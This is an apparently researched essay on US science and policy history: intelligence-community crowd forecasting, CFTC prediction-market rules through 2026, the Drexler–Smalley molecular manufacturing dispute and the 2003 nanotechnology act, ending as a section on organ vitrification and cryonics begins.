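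To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. All knew the market or ACE at first hand. Their jobs ranged from regional analyst to ambassador and national security adviser, and the median interviewee had spent 12 years in government. The researchers had drawn five hypotheses from earlier scholarship on how organisations adopt technology, how people take in information about risk, and how bureaucracies behave:

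| Hypothesis | What it says | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Lack of interest | Analysts and decision-makers did not find numerical probabilities useful | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy | People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Ease of use | The platforms seemed hard to use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | People did not understand the methods or reasoning behind the numbers | 8% |

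The shares add up to more than 100% because most answers fitted more than one hypothesis. With 25 people, 60% is fifteen interviews and 48% is twelve, so the gap between them could easily be chance. The gap between the top three and the bottom two is much too big to be chance.

On bureaucratic politics, several people said no agency had the job of bringing new analytic tools into use across the intelligence community. One called the method disruptive because it gave everyone's opinion the same weight, whatever their rank. Another thought middle managers feared a written record of their mistakes.

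The lack of interest came from senior officials. One interviewee said few big decisions depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" by asking questions with measurable answers when officials cared about other questions. A third said officials would always put such forecasts in the stack of things they meant to read.

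Most of the people who complained of a lack of interest thought the market needed one senior official to ask for the number, not a change of culture. Some suggested getting a few forecasts into the President's Daily Brief. That would have dealt with the incentives too, because analysts write what their most important readers ask for. Sixty percent of interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, while others warned that people would treat this as a formality.

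Samotin and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They found interviewees through forecasting projects, academic contacts, and colleagues whom those people suggested, so the sample probably doesn't represent the intelligence agencies as a whole. They tested hypotheses they had chosen in advance, although they also looked for answers that didn't fit. And they recorded what people believed about the causes, which may be wrong. A fourth problem is that their main question asked how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, so they had to infer explanations from advice. They also counted an answer towards a hypothesis if any one researcher thought it was related.

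Stigma was not among the five hypotheses, and no interviewee quoted in the study mentions stigma, the 2003 market, the Extropians or gambling. The closest remark came from an analyst who showed contempt for the forecasters as idle colleagues, having taken them for "people who were bored in the IC who did not have an actual job" (the IC is the intelligence community). When the researchers asked which part of government should run a future platform, nobody chose the Defense Department and three people said it would be a bad choice, but the study doesn't connect this with DARPA's experience.

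The interviewees' silence about the 2003 affair doesn't rule out stigma as a cause. About half of them had joined the government since roughly 2010 and would not have seen the affair from inside. Stigma could also have deterred the senior champion many of them wanted, earlier and without their seeing it. Still, the reasons they gave would apply equally to a forecasting tool with no history of controversy.

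Crowd forecasting continued after 2020. That year Britain's government was starting an internal platform, Cosmic Bazaar, which Samotin and colleagues recommended as a comparison for testing whether a different design would get more use. In the United States, a public forecasting site that began at Georgetown University as Foretell moved to a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the defence and intelligence agencies, and then to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. None of the three was an office that writes intelligence reports, so the site faced the same difficulty as the classified market, and it was also run from outside the intelligence agencies.

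### Congress writes a list

In 2010, the year the classified market opened, Congress changed the law on betting for money. Section 745 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, covers event contracts, the legal name for the contracts that prediction markets trade. It lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, bar an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that violates federal or state law. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule.

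Three of the five kinds of bets listed in the 2010 statute resemble those Dorgan objected to at his press conference, and he and Wyden were both still in the Senate that year. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon's market influenced the statute. Anyone listing bets that the public would find repugnant would probably begin with killing, and the other two items, crime and gaming, have little to do with what happened in 2003.

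In the Senate debate of July 2010, senators gave a different reason for the list. Dianne Feinstein of California argued that an attack or a war is a real commercial risk for many businesses, but that a futures contract to protect them would also be a bet on threats to national security. Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, agreed. Her examples were contracts on the Super Bowl and the Kentucky Derby, which she saw as plain gambling. Feinstein's worry resembles Dorgan's, but she was discussing firms insuring themselves, not a government buying forecasts. The drafters may have had the 2003 affair in mind, but the text of the statute can't settle the question. A draft or staff memo that mentioned the affair would.

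The CFTC's 2011 rule went further than Congress had. According to the law firm Cahill (2026), the rule banned contracts in all five categories but did not define the categories or require the public-interest judgement that the statute calls for. Cahill adds that nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

### Betting for money comes back

The biggest dispute was about elections. Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC had licensed in 2020, wanted to offer contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC refused in 2023, and Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal judge held that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so they were not on the list, and the judge did not decide whether they were against the public interest. The CFTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in May 2025 after the change of president, according to the law firm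 Mayer Brown (2026).

Polymarket, which ran on cryptocurrency, stopped serving Americans after a settlement with the CFTC in 2022, but traders elsewhere bet more than $3 billion there on the 2024 presidential election. In 2025 it bought a licensed American exchange to return to the US market. By then journalists were quoting prediction market prices much as they quote polls, which is close to the use Hanson had hoped for in 1990. In December 2026 the financial site EconoTimes ran a headline on the 95% chance Kalshi's traders gave to an interest rate rise that month.

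More money also gave people with inside information a reason to trade, which the stakes of a few tens of dollars in DARPA's design had not. Mayer Brown reports that early in 2026 an exchange closed two cases in which it had accused its own members of trading on nonpublic information, and that the CFTC's enforcement division responded in February with an advisory on prediction markets. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a further rule under which exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and reporting will move to the system used for futures from 29 January 2027.

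Insider betting is a problem for the theory behind prediction markets, which depend on informed traders. The people who know most about a secret operation are those taking part in it. In 2003, Wyden worried that terrorists would bet on their own plans. An official who bets on a military operation would likewise improve the forecast by revealing secret information.

### The rule of 4 December 2026

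In June 2024, under President Biden, the CFTC proposed a rule specifying which event contracts were contrary to the public interest. It withdrew the proposal in February 2026, citing among other things the litigation over whether states could regulate these markets. On 12 June it published a new one, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which proposed a definition of gaming and a test for when a contract "involves" a listed activity. The public had until 27 July to comment.

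The commission approved the final version on 4 December. It announced in a press release that the rule amends Regulation 40.11, which dates from 2011, and adds an appendix, but the release did not explain the provisions, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The details below come from EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

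The five categories stay, but a contract that falls into one of them is no longer banned automatically. The CFTC has 90 days to decide, unless the exchange agrees to more:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | Deadline for the CFTC to open a review, counting from the contract's listing |
| 15 | The exchange must have the CFTC's concerns in writing |
| 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards |
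| 60 | The CFTC's head of market oversight may recommend a decision, if the general counsel agrees |
| 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
| 90 | The commission may issue a final order |

If the commission issues no order by the deadline, the contract may stay on the market, so delay favours the exchange. In 2011 the default was the opposite.

The commission weighs a contract's usefulness for hedging and for price discovery, which means finding out through trading what something is worth or how likely it is. It also considers whether the outcome would be hard to settle honestly, whether traders could manipulate it, and whether the contract invites people to misuse confidential information. The CFTC has said in advance that it expects to find contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases.

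Most of the contracts DARPA planned would pass. Contracts on economic growth in Saudi Arabia or on world trade, for example, fall outside the rule's five categories. The casualty contracts would face more difficulty because the rule also covers contracts that settle on the extent of a listed activity, such as the number of American soldiers killed in a war or of Westerners killed by terrorists. The Arafat contract that Dorgan cited would be a bet on an assassination and would almost certainly fail. The regulator's position is now close to that of the market's defenders in 2003, who held that most of these contracts were harmless and some were useful, but it agrees with the senators about the ones they read aloud.

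The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. It does not settle who regulates the other contracts on these exchanges. In the autumn of 2026 the CFTC proposed another rule to confirm its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, which it believes states cannot regulate, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Several states consider sports contracts unlicensed gambling and have gone to court over them.

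## Why did Washington fund nanotechnology but not Drexler's version of it?

In July 2003, when Ron Wyden was attacking the Pentagon's betting market, he was also the lead sponsor of a Senate bill to expand federal research on nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. The bill, which President Bush signed that December, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The House of Representatives had wanted the law to include a study of molecular manufacturing, the proposal that had made nanotechnology famous, but Congress changed the subject of the study before the bill reached the president.

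### How molecular manufacturing would work

Living cells already build things one molecule at a time. Their ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order that genes specify. In 1981 Eric Drexler, who had come to the subject from the space-colony movement and was working in a space laboratory at MIT, argued in a scientific journal that engineers could design their own proteins to serve as machine parts. Machines made from these parts could then build a second generation of machines, which could make devices with their atoms in chosen places.

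In *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for the general public, Drexler called the later machines assemblers. An assembler's arm would press a small, reactive group of atoms against a chosen spot on the object being built. With the right chemistry, the group would bond to the object and come away from the arm, which would then fetch another. Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules that collide at random, so they can choose the ingredients and the temperature but not which molecules meet. An assembler would control where each reaction happened by positioning its arm. Supporters call this method mechanosynthesis.

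A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. An ounce of table salt contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms, and a machine that placed a billion of them a second would need 19 million years. Assemblers would therefore have to build copies of themselves first. After 60 doublings there would be about 10^18 of them, enough to place the same number of atoms in under a thousandth of a second. Drexler himself described the danger that if such machines escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might consume the living world, a possibility that became known as "grey goo".

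Drexler worked out the engineering for his version of nanotechnology in *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook full of equations. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* reports that he and Chris Phoenix, who ran a small group studying the technology's consequences, argued in 2004 that desktop-sized factories would be better than microscopic machines that copy themselves. In such a factory, molecular machines would add reactive fragments to tiny blocks, and larger robots would join the blocks into bigger ones until the product was large enough to pick up.

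The foundation Open Philanthropy examined the proposal around 2015 as a possible source of global catastrophe, and its review lists the performance Drexler expected. His machines would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and each would carry out more than a million operations a second. A factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so if each operation placed one atom, the factory would need some five million billion devices working at once. It could also make another factory in under three hours, and if each copy did the same, one factory could become more than 200 within a day. People who take the proposal seriously therefore expect both great wealth and cheap weapons from it.

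Federal agencies mostly fund nanotechnology other than Drexler's version. The government's definition covers structures between 1 and 100 nanometres that have new properties because of their size, and it does not require placing molecules one by one.

| Approach | How the molecules get into place | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoscale materials | Bulk processing, which controls their average size and composition | Particles in sunscreen |
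| Molecular self-assembly | They drift in a liquid and stick where their shapes and charges match | Folded DNA structures |
| Molecular manufacturing | A programmed machine presses each fragment against a chosen site | The ribosome is the nearest natural case |

### From Drexler's book to a national initiative

In June 1992, Drexler testified to a subcommittee about technologies for a sustainable world, at the invitation of Senator Al Gore. He said that controlling matter molecule by molecule could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) recounts that Gore knew about the 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined arranging atoms at will. Gore was enthusiastic about Drexler's ideas, but no programme followed.

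Many scientists were already hostile to Drexler's ideas. *Science* called him "the apostle of nanotechnology" in 1991 and quoted a critic who preferred the word "nanoreligion". Some researchers avoided the association. Stan Williams, who founded a laboratory at Hewlett-Packard, told the anthropologist Chris Toumey that he had named it Quantum Science Research to escape the "negative connotations" of nanotechnology. According to Toumey's *Apostolic Succession* (2005), Williams had spent about 15 years distancing himself from Drexler. He eventually adopted the word "nanotechnology" because the public was already using it.

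Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, turned nanotechnology into a federal programme. In 1991 he ran a programme of about $3 million on making very small particles. In 1997 he helped organise a workshop comparing American research with that of other countries. Its report put federal spending at $115 million, scattered among agencies, while Japan and Europe had comprehensive programmes. Roco then chaired a working group that drafted a plan, and on 11 March 1999 he spent two hours presenting it to Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, who worked on technology policy in the White House. The plan beat the competing proposals. Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000, and that autumn Congress approved about $465 million, 72% more than the year before.

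Roco's colleagues sold the plan mainly on economic competition. The Cold War no longer justified funding for basic science, and semiconductor companies worried about how much longer they could keep shrinking their chips. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist at Rice University, told a House committee that the money would go to many small laboratories instead of one giant project. Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Senate's Republican leader, liked that some of those laboratories might be in his state.

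McCray also finds Drexler's influence in how officials promoted nanotechnology. In 1998 Lane told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. In his speech, Clinton imagined materials ten times as strong as steel and the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. This language resembles Drexler's, but we can't tell how many votes it won. Industry support, regional interest and fear of Japan would have been strong arguments for the budget even without talk of self-repairing objects.

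### Bill Joy's essay

In April 2000, while Congress was considering the nanotechnology funding, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy named self-replicating machines as one of the technologies that could destroy humanity, and he wanted researchers to give up the dangerous work. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, and Drexler's own book had described most of what frightened him.

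The initiative's advocates worried about a backlash like the one against genetically modified food. At a Senate hearing that May, Christopher Bond, who chaired the panel responsible for the National Science Foundation's budget, spoke of the "hysteria and fear" surrounding those crops. But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay affected the debate in Congress that summer, and judging by the size of the increase, the essay probably did the programme no harm.

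Drexler believes that Joy's essay hurt him instead. By his account, which Toumey reports, the initiative's leaders feared that the public would turn against nanotechnology, so they tried to discredit Joy by telling people that molecular manufacturing was impossible. The timing partly supports him, since the best-known attack on assemblers, by Smalley, appeared 17 months after Joy's essay. But scientists had been rejecting Drexler's ideas for a decade by then, and Williams had been keeping his distance since around 1990. Joy's essay made it harder to leave open whether assemblers were possible. Promoters of nanotechnology had been able to ignore assemblers or benefit from their glamour, but now anyone who called them possible also had to explain why they were safe.

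### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had once admired Drexler. He had called himself "a fan of Eric" and given Drexler's books to influential people at Rice, and he later acknowledged in print that *Engines of Creation* had awakened his interest in nanotechnology. Toumey writes that this interest eventually led to Smalley's Nobel Prize, which can't be right, because Smalley shared the prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, in 1985, a year before the book came out.

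In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers could never work, for two reasons. In a chemical reaction, he wrote, between five and fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together in a space about a nanometre wide. A machine would have to hold each of those atoms to control the reaction, but its fingers, also made of atoms, could not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He called the second problem "sticky fingers", because an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and often could not be released in the right place.

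Drexler and several colleagues replied that an assembler doesn't need a finger for each atom. It only has to bring two reactive groups together at the right place and angle, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the forces between the atoms complete the reaction. The fat fingers argument therefore fails as a general proof of impossibility, because ribosomes are molecular machines that control where bonds form. Smalley's objection still applies to a machine that would steer every atom independently, and some of Drexler's popular writing suggests such a machine. Drexler has since told Open Philanthropy that building literally "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popularisation.

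The sticky fingers objection is harder to answer in general. A tool works if the fragment bonds more strongly to the product than to the tool, which depends on the particular atoms. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can sense and move single atoms, to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. In 2003 a group in Osaka used a different kind of probe to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. These experiments show that stickiness can be overcome in some cases, but not that anyone can find a suitable tool for every step in building a complicated object. Drexler's proposal needs a long series of such tools that hardly ever fail.

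The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley took it as agreed that an assembler with fingers would fail and asked what would replace the fingers. If the answer was something like an enzyme, he wrote, it would have to work in water and could not make steel or silicon. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents, but this did little to help Drexler's case on silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would bring parts together with conveyors and positioning devices, without any solvent. Smalley replied that simply pushing molecules together doesn't make them react as desired, and he ended by complaining about grey goo: "You and people around you have scared our children."

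None of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that this exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, had a stronger objection than either of Smalley's. The machines in cells work in water, where molecules constantly jostle them, and run on different principles from the rigid gears and bearings in Drexler's designs. If Jones is right, the ribosome shows that soft, wet machines can build things but is little evidence that stiff, dry ones can. Jones also doubted that engineers could use soft machines to build stiff ones, as Drexler had proposed in 1981. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought molecular manufacturing might work, but only with a limited range of materials.

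### Three words in the 2003 act

Molecular manufacturing did well at first in the House. On 9 April 2003 the Science Committee heard from Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Kurzweil (2003) told the members that the social effects of nanotechnology might become the hardest issue facing policymakers in the coming decades. On 1 May the committee adopted by voice vote an amendment by David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, that ordered a feasibility study, according to the House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Six days later the House passed the bill 405 to 19, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

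The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) would have given the National Academy of Sciences three years to report on the state of molecular manufacturing, the main barriers to it and the relevant research. The Academy was also to seek a consensus on whether the technology was feasible and, if so, to estimate when industry could use it and recommend a research agenda. Supporters had wanted such a review for years.

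Wyden's bill in the Senate began without any such study, although its definition of nanotechnology was close to Drexler's. The U.S. Senate's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) defined it as the ability to work "atom-by-atom, to create large structures with fundamentally new molecular organization". John McCain's Commerce Committee replaced the whole text in September. The Senate passed a further version on 18 November, and the House accepted it two days later by voice vote, according to NIH's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. The law that came out of this, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), differs from the House bill in these ways:

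| | House bill, May 2003 | Law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What to assess | Feasibility of "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale" | Feasibility of doing this by "molecular self-assembly" |
| Further questions | Barriers, relevant research, timetable, research agenda | None |
| Safety study | Self-replicating machines and their release into nature, the spread of molecular manufacturing, encryption, defences, brain enhancement, AI | The same list without the spread of molecular manufacturing |
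| Deadline | Three years for feasibility, six for safety | Both in the first outside review, due by June 2005 |

Three words added to the main sentence, "molecular self-assembly for", turned an open question into one that chemists had already answered, since laboratories were already making structures by self-assembly. Paul Holister, a nanotechnology consultant, compared the new study to asking whether a sharp knife could sharpen a stick. He first thought the wording was a politician's mistake, but changed his mind when people who knew the bill told him it was deliberate.

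The best evidence that the study of molecular manufacturing was deliberately removed from the bill comes from the lobbyists who took credit for it. The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, said in its newsletter that the bill no longer contained "an elaborate feasibility study of Drexler style molecular manufacturing". Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, told the journalist Howard Lovy that alliance leaders had gone to McCain's staff about the "troublesome" section and argued that the government should focus on technologies with fairly clear market potential in the next 15 years or so. Mark Modzelewski, who ran the alliance, said that neither scientists nor Congress had wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Rawstern, an editor sympathetic to Drexler, compiled these statements in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*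 (2003), a page intended to get the study restored. He chose the quotations to make the alliance look bad, but Lovy and the newsletter agree on what the lobbyists wanted, and the law gave it to them. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence, however, and none of this shows what McCain's staff thought.

Saving money can't have been the motive, because the Congressional Budget Office estimated that all the bill's outside advice and studies together would cost about $700,000 a year. Fear of the subject explains the edit better, though not completely. Congress took out the question of whether anybody could build Drexler's machines, but it was willing to study their dangers. It kept the study of self-replicating machines and their release into nature, which Tinker had also called troublesome, and even told the programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing AI that "exceeds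 human capacity".

### Was Drexler pushed aside?

Drexler's supporters see the 2003 act as part of a longer story in which his vision won the money and chemists and businesses then took it over. Peterson blamed "entrenched interests" for the lost study. Around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's lecture, Adam Keiper made a version of this case in *The Wall Street Journal* and on a blog at The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics. He wrote that none of the initiative's billions had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed, though members of Congress had seemed to have that kind in mind when they voted for the money.

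Jones replied under the post that this account was "hugely misleading at almost every point". He wrote that Feynman's lecture was a loose set of ideas with no single vision that Drexler could have inherited, and that the account understated the originality of Drexler, who had drawn heavily on biology. The research that agencies paid for came from chemistry, physics and materials science, and only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology was in the United States. The American quarrel didn't matter in China, Korea and Japan. Jones later reviewed McCray's subsequent book on O'Neill and Drexler in *New Dawn Fades?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He rejected the "standard conspiracy theory" that business interests had suppressed Drexler's version. He argued that science is competitive and nobody runs it from the top, so he would have expected a talented group somewhere to take up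 the idea and become famous.

The evidence favours Jones on where the research came from. Toumey asked the scientists behind the main instruments of nanotechnology whether Drexler had influenced them. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope, said that Drexler had "no inspiration and no influence" on his work. Don Eigler of IBM, who first moved single atoms with the microscope, said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". The citation record supports their accounts, which is useful because people who had spent years avoiding Drexler might well understate a debt to him. Drexler's 1981 paper never received more than five citations a year in the late 1980s. Toumey did find an exception in protein design, where the biologist Carl Pabo told him that the paper had been a key source of his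 motivation. Drexler himself told Toumey that he would never suggest that his studies had inspired most of what is now called nanotechnology. He thought those fields had adopted the name and inherited some of the excitement.

On the 2003 lobbying, the record supports Drexler's side. An interested party asked for the study's removal, and Congress removed it. Jones's remark about competitive science explains why nobody had built a nanofactory, but it doesn't explain why Congress chose not to ask about one.

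A small group probably could not have seized the prize on its own either. Jones himself told Open Philanthropy that significantly expanding the field would take about $150 million over ten years, and he acknowledged that ambitious, uncertain projects have trouble getting grants. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* was less sympathetic to Keiper. It pointed mainly to Moriarty, who had won funding in Britain for experiments on the subject, and advised the Americans to do the same and impress the government with results. Moriarty's grant shows that a public funder would consider the question when an established physicist proposed a definite experiment, but one grant is far less than the programme that Jones had costed.

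### New names for an old proposal

In 2006 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, delivered the review that Congress had ordered. The report reprinted the clause on self-assembly, but the committee looked at Drexler's proposal anyway. It gave the subject four pages under the heading "Technical Feasibility of Site-Specific Chemistry for Large-Scale Manufacturing", which most readers of *Engines of Creation* wouldn't have understood. Because of the three added words, Drexler's supporters still didn't get a full inquiry with a timetable and a research agenda.

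The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such manufacturing systems, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. In Drexler's summary, the committee found that his analysis rested on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions, and that research in this direction deserved support. Keiper thought that summary fair. It is accurate, but a reader could miss that the committee had set aside the performance figures that make the proposal exciting. The Foresight Institute goes further on its page, claiming that nobody has suggested any flaws in the analysis, which overlooks the criticisms by Jones and Moriarty.

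The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had been harsher in a 2004 report, writing that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that the report covered the subject in only two pages and cited little beyond the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The report's criticism may also have been aimed at the free-roaming assemblers Drexler described in 1986 rather than the factories he described in 1992.

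Drexler's side changed its vocabulary too. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several of the Energy Department's national laboratories, published the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*. The roadmap gave self-replication less prominence and proposed intermediate steps, such as frameworks of DNA and protein that would hold working parts in position. "Atomically precise manufacturing" became the usual name for the goal. The claim also became narrower. In 1986 Drexler had written that assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, but he later told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a universal assembler.

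Under the new name, the idea won some federal money. In 2008 DARPA, the agency behind the betting market, and a Texas state fund backed a $9.7 million project led by Zyvex, a firm that the software entrepreneur James Von Ehr had founded to pursue Drexler's goal. The method used a microscope tip to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, so that new silicon would grow only in the gaps. This is atomic precision with a programmable tool, so Keiper's claim that no federal money had gone to anything of the kind was too strong if it covered the Pentagon. But the project aimed to make tiny silicon structures, a much smaller ambition than building a factory.

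The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* reports approvingly that by 2016 the Energy Department's Advanced Manufacturing Office was promoting atomically precise manufacturing by name. The office existed to help industry use less energy, which gave the idea a purpose unrelated to abundance or grey goo. The idea also had a supporter there in David Forrest, an engineer who managed the work and had signed the 2001 reply to Smalley with Drexler. A few officials did take up the vision, then, once they could describe it as a way of making better membranes and catalysts, which partly answers Jones's sceptical question about why nobody had.

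Open Philanthropy reviewed the field and did not recommend funding it. It found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible, and it couldn't tell whether speeding up the work would do more good than harm, given the weapons it might be used to make. The specialists it consulted were less worried about grey goo. Drexler told the foundation that grey goo could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design the machines on purpose.

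### What the government pays for now

The National Nanotechnology Initiative has outlasted its spending authority under the 2003 act. The authorisations ended with the 2008 financial year, and bills to renew them failed in three later Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Agencies kept funding it through their ordinary budgets. McCray estimated that total spending would be close to $25 billion by the end of the Obama administration.

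President Biden's budget for 2025 asked for about $2.2 billion more. The initiative divides that spending into foundational research, applications, equipment, education and responsible development, with no category for molecular manufacturing. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, one of the initiative's main funders, by more than half, though Congress kept most of the money. The argument was about how much to spend on ordinary nanoscale research. The federal government supports work relevant to Drexler's proposal as protein design, DNA nanotechnology or the manufacture of quantum devices. The most direct attempts at mechanosynthesis have been privately funded. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of Drexler's longtime allies, have developed their designs with CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company.

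The first step proposed in Drexler's 1981 paper has held up best. He expected that people could design new proteins before they could predict how natural ones fold, and in 2003 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle made a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Chemists have also made a crude artificial counterpart of the ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester described a small molecule that travels along a track and joins the amino acids it meets in order. It took about 36 hours to join three, a rate some forty billion times slower than the million operations a second that Drexler expected from each device in a factory.

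No laboratory has come close to the later steps. In 2012 Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney used a scanning tunnelling microscope to place a single phosphorus atom in silicon and make a working transistor, so machine-guided chemistry can produce a useful device on a surface. A factory would also have to build solid objects in three dimensions, with millions of tools working in parallel and one machine making the parts of the next. Moriarty's group, which set out to test designs by Freitas and Merkle for building diamond, flipped pairs of silicon atoms but built no diamond.

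Around 2015, Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. The other three specialists thought it was further off. Neither the investment nor the agreement followed, so the decade since then is weak evidence of who was right.

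## How did organ preservation win public money while cryonics was shut out?

Cryonicists hoped that machines like Drexler's would one day repair the people they had frozen. In 1985 one of them, Mike Darwin, told a meeting of cryobiologists that cryonicists were counting on molecular repair, and a scientist in the audience shouted that this was "pure science fiction". Cryobiologists study how cold affects living cells, tissues and organs. They had a similar goal, to cool an organ, store it for years and bring it back to life. In 2020 the National Science Foundation gave a research centre with that aim $26 million over five years, but cryonics still has no public programme.

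### Ice, poison and cracks

In a 1984 review, Peter Mazur, a cryobiologist and an opponent of cryonics, described how the effect of freezing on a cell depends on the speed of cooling. Down to about −5 °C, neither the cell nor the fluid around it freezes. Between −5 and −15 °C, ice forms in the fluid, but the cell's membrane keeps it out. Water then flows out of the cell and joins the ice. If cooling is slow, the cell dries out until too little water is left to freeze. With faster cooling, water can't escape in time and freezes inside, which usually kills the cell. The threshold is about 3 °C a minute for a human embryo in a protective solution, and more than 1,000 °C a minute for a red blood cell.

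Cryonics organisations in the 1980s cooled a body by 3 or 4 °C an hour, slowly enough for ice to form outside the cells rather than inside them. Darwin therefore had good reason to disagree with Alan Trounson, an expert on freezing embryos, who insisted in their 1990 debate on Australian television that ice would form inside the brain cells of cryonics patients. But slow freezing still ruins an organ. The salts left in the shrinking cells reach harmful concentrations, and the ice outside can tear the capillaries that the organ needs when its blood supply returns. A kidney cannot survive without its capillaries, whereas a sperm sample can still be useful after losing half its cells.

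Vitrification avoids the ice by replacing much of the water in the tissue with cryoprotectants, chemicals such as ethylene glycol that keep water molecules from lining up into crystals. If the organ cools fast enough, the solution inside it thickens until it becomes a glass at around −120 °C. But cryoprotectants are poisonous at the concentration required, about half of the solution. A weaker solution does less harm but needs faster cooling. Researchers add the chemicals in steps and at low temperatures, where they do less damage.

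Warming is harder still. Tiny seeds of ice form in the glass when it is too cold for them to grow, then grow quickly as the organ warms, so the organ has to warm faster than it cooled. Heating it from outside expands the surface before the middle, and Erik Finger, a transplant surgeon at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that the organ can then crack like an ice cube dropped into water.

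Size makes all this worse, because the time heat takes to reach the middle of an object grows with the square of its width. A pig's kidney weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundred times as much as a rat's, so it is about 4.6 times as wide and takes about 21 times as long to warm through. Finger's colleague John Bischof, an engineer, found a way to warm the whole organ at once. His group filled its blood vessels with iron oxide nanoparticles before cooling it, then heated the particles with an electromagnetic field. Nobody has an equivalent method for cooling, so heat still has to leave through the surface.

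A human body is much thicker than a kidney. Cryonics teams also start after legal death, when the cells have begun to run short of oxygen, and they can't thaw a patient to check the result.

### Friends in the 1960s, opponents by 1982

Darwin's *Cold War* (1991) is the fullest history of how the two groups fell out. He became president of the cryonics organisation Alcor in 1982 and called himself one of the "generals" in the conflict, so his account needs checking against other documents where possible.

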